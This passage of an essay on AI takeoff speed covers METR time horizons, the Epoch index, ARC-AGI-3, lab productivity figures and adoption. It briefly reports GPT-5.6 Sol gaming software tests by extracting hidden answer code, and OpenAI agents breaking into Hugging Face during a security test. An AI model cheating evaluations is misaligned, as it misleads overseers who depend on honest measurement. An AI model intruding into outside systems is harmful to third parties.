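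However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size. The past record can't show how many they would find.

Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, and power shortages or local opposition to data centres could slow it further.

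Other limits could make an acceleration brief. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two parts of training cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if that part becomes free.

An acceleration might also be limited to a few fields. AI can improve fastest at tasks with quick, reliable tests, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think software and mathematics could therefore advance very rapidly while AI improves slowly at work that is harder to test. Capability would then rise suddenly by some measures but not by others.

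### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's spending.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
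| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their productivity gain from Claude | about 4-fold in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding models internally | up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on AI by the median researcher | from near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

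Everything in the table is rising, but none of it measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and spending measures the resources used, not the results. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Even if the fourfold gain for engineers is accurate, research would speed up by less. If AI makes half the work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 62.5% of the original time, so research is 1.6 times as fast. In a METR survey, technical workers from more than one company reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

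Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. Tadepalli describes how the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check which parts of the research AI hasn't automated.

The hardest tasks to automate may come to limit the pace of progress. In the companies' own test results, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people at optimisation problems even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models still fail most complex debugging problems.

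Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

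For now, we have to rely partly on forecasts. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because an AI system might build its successor alone but take as long as people do.

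## What measurements of current AI show

Unlike chess ratings, most tests of general AI soon stop showing progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for further gains to show. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes trends hard to track, because each test has its own curve and points on one test can't be converted into points on the next. METR tried to get around this by rating tasks by how long they take people.

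### How METR estimates a time horizon

Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method in three steps. Researchers first record how long skilled people take to do each task. They then have an AI system attempt the tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%, or some other chosen level. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the system itself may finish them in minutes.

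The curve METR fits is a close relative of the Elo formula, with each task in the role of an opponent:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus raises this weakness when he objects that success half the time is a long way from reliability.

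The choice of success rate affects the shape of the curve because b changes from model to model. If b were constant, all the horizons would double together. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that, on the same set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that the 80% horizon had reached four hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The 50% horizon rose fairly steadily over those months, while the 80% horizon barely moved and then jumped, although METR also changed its tasks in between.

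### How fast the horizon doubles

METR (2026) published a larger set of 228 tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time it found depends on where the trend starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project are all around four months, or eightfold growth a year.

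The apparent super-exponential growth in the table could come from a single change of pace around the start of 2024, because the periods overlap. For growth to be super-exponential, doubling times would have had to keep getting shorter after 2024, but the four-month estimate is longer than the 89-day one. The later estimates don't establish a slowdown either, since some of them use the 80% horizon and so aren't directly comparable with the others.

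*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies could increase the computing power for this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget, so the essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

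The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out the second kind, because METR may have given its harder tasks to its more skilled testers.

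Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with another agent, and few penalize mistakes. These faults make it hard to tell what a four-hour horizon means for office work, but they would affect the shape of the curve only if models improved at a different rate on realistic work.

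A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

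The best models were still in the easy stretch at the beginning of 2024, so any doubling time measured from that date makes progress look faster than it was. But they left that stretch around the end of the year, when OpenAI's o1 reached a horizon of 40 minutes, and their horizons kept doubling about as fast as before. If each doubling had become harder, the models' underlying ability must have been rising faster.

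### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails, but by 2026 it was running out of the second kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set of tasks nearly saturated, less than a month after its release. The set has 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

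Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model's time horizon were estimated from those five alone, and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, solving three of them instead of two would make its estimated horizon four times as long.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the same tasks. The horizon was therefore doubling about once a year if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and every six weeks if it was 66. METR's results for these two models are consistent with either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

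Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model before it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was treated, and considered neither figure reliable. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five selected tasks instead.

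### Exponential or super-exponential

The best-known super-exponential forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's page called this strong evidence against the curve, because no model seemed likely to improve on GPT-5 eightfold within months. No model did so in 2025, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast.

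Forecasters have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR researcher, reports that her January 2026 predictions for the whole year already felt much too conservative by March. Errors in both directions within nine months suggest that any single model is a poor guide to the overall trend, because capabilities rise in steps as new models are released.

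Those who favour a super-exponential curve mostly grant that an ordinary exponential fits the data about as well. Their main argument concerns what they call meta-skills, such as planning and correcting one's own errors. A ten-hour programming task requires more of these than a one-hour task does. But a ten-million-year task would require hardly any skill that a one-million-year task doesn't, since anyone who can make steady progress for a million years can presumably continue. Each doubling of the horizon should therefore eventually become easier than the last.

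Critics of the argument point to chess, where planning and tactical judgment are also meta-skills. By the same reasoning, it should be easier for programs to improve from 3400 to 3500 Elo than from 2400 to 2500, but the chess record shows no such acceleration. Defenders answer that a program at 3400 is far beyond any person and perhaps close to perfect play, while a system that can do million-year tasks might only be about as good as the best people. They think going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks is like gaining a tiny fraction of an Elo point near the top of the human range, while going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks is more like gaining 100 points.

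The defenders are right that the two scales behave differently, as a simple model shows. Suppose an AI system makes fatal errors at a constant rate during a task. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by the number of fatal errors per hour. Let that error rate fall by the same amount each year:

| Year | Fatal errors per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours |
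| 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the horizon follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time. If the error rate instead halved every year, it would never reach zero, and the horizon would grow exponentially. So the meta-skills argument amounts to a claim that systems will become skilled enough that the length of a task stops mattering. This may well be true, but horizons of a few hours are weak evidence either way.

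### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a different method to extend a trend beyond the life of a single test. It calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating how difficult each test is and how able each model is. Models that took both an old test and a new one allow Epoch to place the two tests on the same scale, much as players who compete in several tournaments make chess ratings comparable across them.

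The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024 and has since been about 15 points a year. Its later estimate, based on data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI's fit, which also uses the leading models between these four, supports one change of pace followed by a straight line. The four scores alone look like steady acceleration, with average gains of about 9.5 points a year between the first and second, 11.5 between the second and third, and 16 between the third and fourth. But o1 was an unusually large advance, so a period that starts with it looks slow.

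That straight line and METR's exponential are probably the same progress in different units, like Elo and ExpElo in chess. Naam reports a rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the later readings.

A linear index can therefore show whether progress has changed speed relative to its past rate, and whether a new model is above the trend. Marcus uses the ECI this way when he notes that Mythos Preview, which caused alarm on METR's chart, was close to the ECI trend. The index can't show that AI's underlying ability is improving linearly. Its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 167 doesn't mean a third more ability than 126, and the next 15 points may not have the same practical value as the last 15.

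Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The figures hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose by more than 20 points. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Prediction then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that this change in pace is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

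### A faster pace inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for acceleration since 2025 comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

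Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models more capable than any the public had seen. Without them, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a reasonable claim but thinks the internal models rule it out.

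Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make what followed look fast. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain much of it.

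Progress among the best public models hasn't accelerated nearly as much. If the leading ECI score had risen by 15 points a year until October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 179, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The two indexes differ, and unreleased models may be well ahead of public ones, so METR could still be right about Anthropic. But the released models alone give good reason to think that progress has continued at its 2024 pace.

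### A test that went from nothing to most of the points

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, looks like the clearest recent case of a jump. It consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI models' scores with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, were:

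| 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds, in Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −919 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −146 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +90 |

A score that can't go below 0% or above 100% tends to follow an S-curve even when ability rises steadily, as a chess program's expected score does against one person. The last column removes this effect by converting each score to the chess rating difference that would produce it. On that scale, the best models gained about 190 points a month from March to July and about 175 a month after that, so their progress was nearly linear.

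Three results are too few to establish a straight line, and the first is so close to zero that it is very imprecise. ARC Prize originally gave the best score in March as 0.37%, which would lower the starting point by about 50 Elo points. The line is also very steep. Chess programs improving by 50 Elo points a year would need two decades to gain as much as these models gained in under six months. Progress this fast could be steady and still give less than a year's warning.

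Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. That difference of 37 percentage points is larger than the whole gain between March and July. A curve drawn from the March score to the 99.9% would combine progress in models with a change in test conditions. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

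Developers can also train for a test once they know what it looks like. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished environments, so models can't memorise the answers, but developers can still train them on similar games. When o3 did remarkably well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice problems. Such training can raise a score quickly without improving the model equally at other tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show how much it contributed.

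AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity doesn't help with ARC-AGI-3, because the test was new in March and had no earlier trend to break. Scores on it went from almost nothing to most of the points, while over the same months the ECI kept rising at about its usual rate. So there was a real and rapid gain in one kind of skill, but no sign of a jump in general capability.

### Progress on real work

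All of these measures favour tasks with clear answers. METR's November 2026 update of its chart, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these show improvement but can't show whether it is linear or exponential.

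OpenAI has measured success on the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these rates for 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling with task length at about the rate in the table, that length doubled roughly twice, or once every three to four months. This is as fast as METR's trend, though the mix of tasks may have changed.

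Naam gets a much less impressive result from OpenAI's data because he looks at 80% success. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach that level only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. The horizons implied by capability scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, the horizon for real work would follow the same exponential about five doublings, or 20 months, behind. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

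Both readings can be right, because agents may be getting much better at finishing long tasks occasionally while hardly improving at finishing short ones reliably, as happened between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on METR's tests. Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

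### Adoption and revenue

Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. Two data points are too few to show whether this growth is linear, exponential or S-shaped. The share would reach half of all firms in about 56 months if growth were linear, 40 months if it followed an S-curve and 33 months if it were exponential.

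Revenue has grown far faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

The two measures can diverge this much because the Census question counts a firm where one team uses a chatbot the same as a firm that depends on AI for everything. Existing customers can also spend more without any new firm adopting AI. In an extreme example, the median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

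The two companies' combined revenue is roughly 0.1% of world output, the same share AI started with in the toy economy where AI output tripled every year. Total growth in that economy looked almost normal for three years. So the lack of a visible effect on world output in 2026 is compatible with a gradual takeoff, a sudden one or none at all.

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that AI's effects will stay gradual. It separates progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which has its own limits. A hospital or a bank has to find out where a product fails, retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators, and better models do little to speed this up. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed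 two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. Surveys had found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argues that Mythos Preview's record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the slow rise in the Census figures.

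One reply is that AI may need less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. A system that could do a whole remote job might fit into a company much as a new employee does. The revenue figures partly support this, but current systems are still unreliable on most long tasks, so firms have had little chance to find out how quickly they could adopt a reliable one.

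Kokotajlo's argument about the point of no return suggests a more serious reply, which is that an AI company can use its best model in its own research on the day the model finishes training. The feedback loop that might produce an explosion therefore doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that much research also depends on slow tests in the outside world, but this applies less to software than to medicine.

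Slow adoption also gives little protection against harm from a system that few people use, because the system can cause harm without any customer adopting it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
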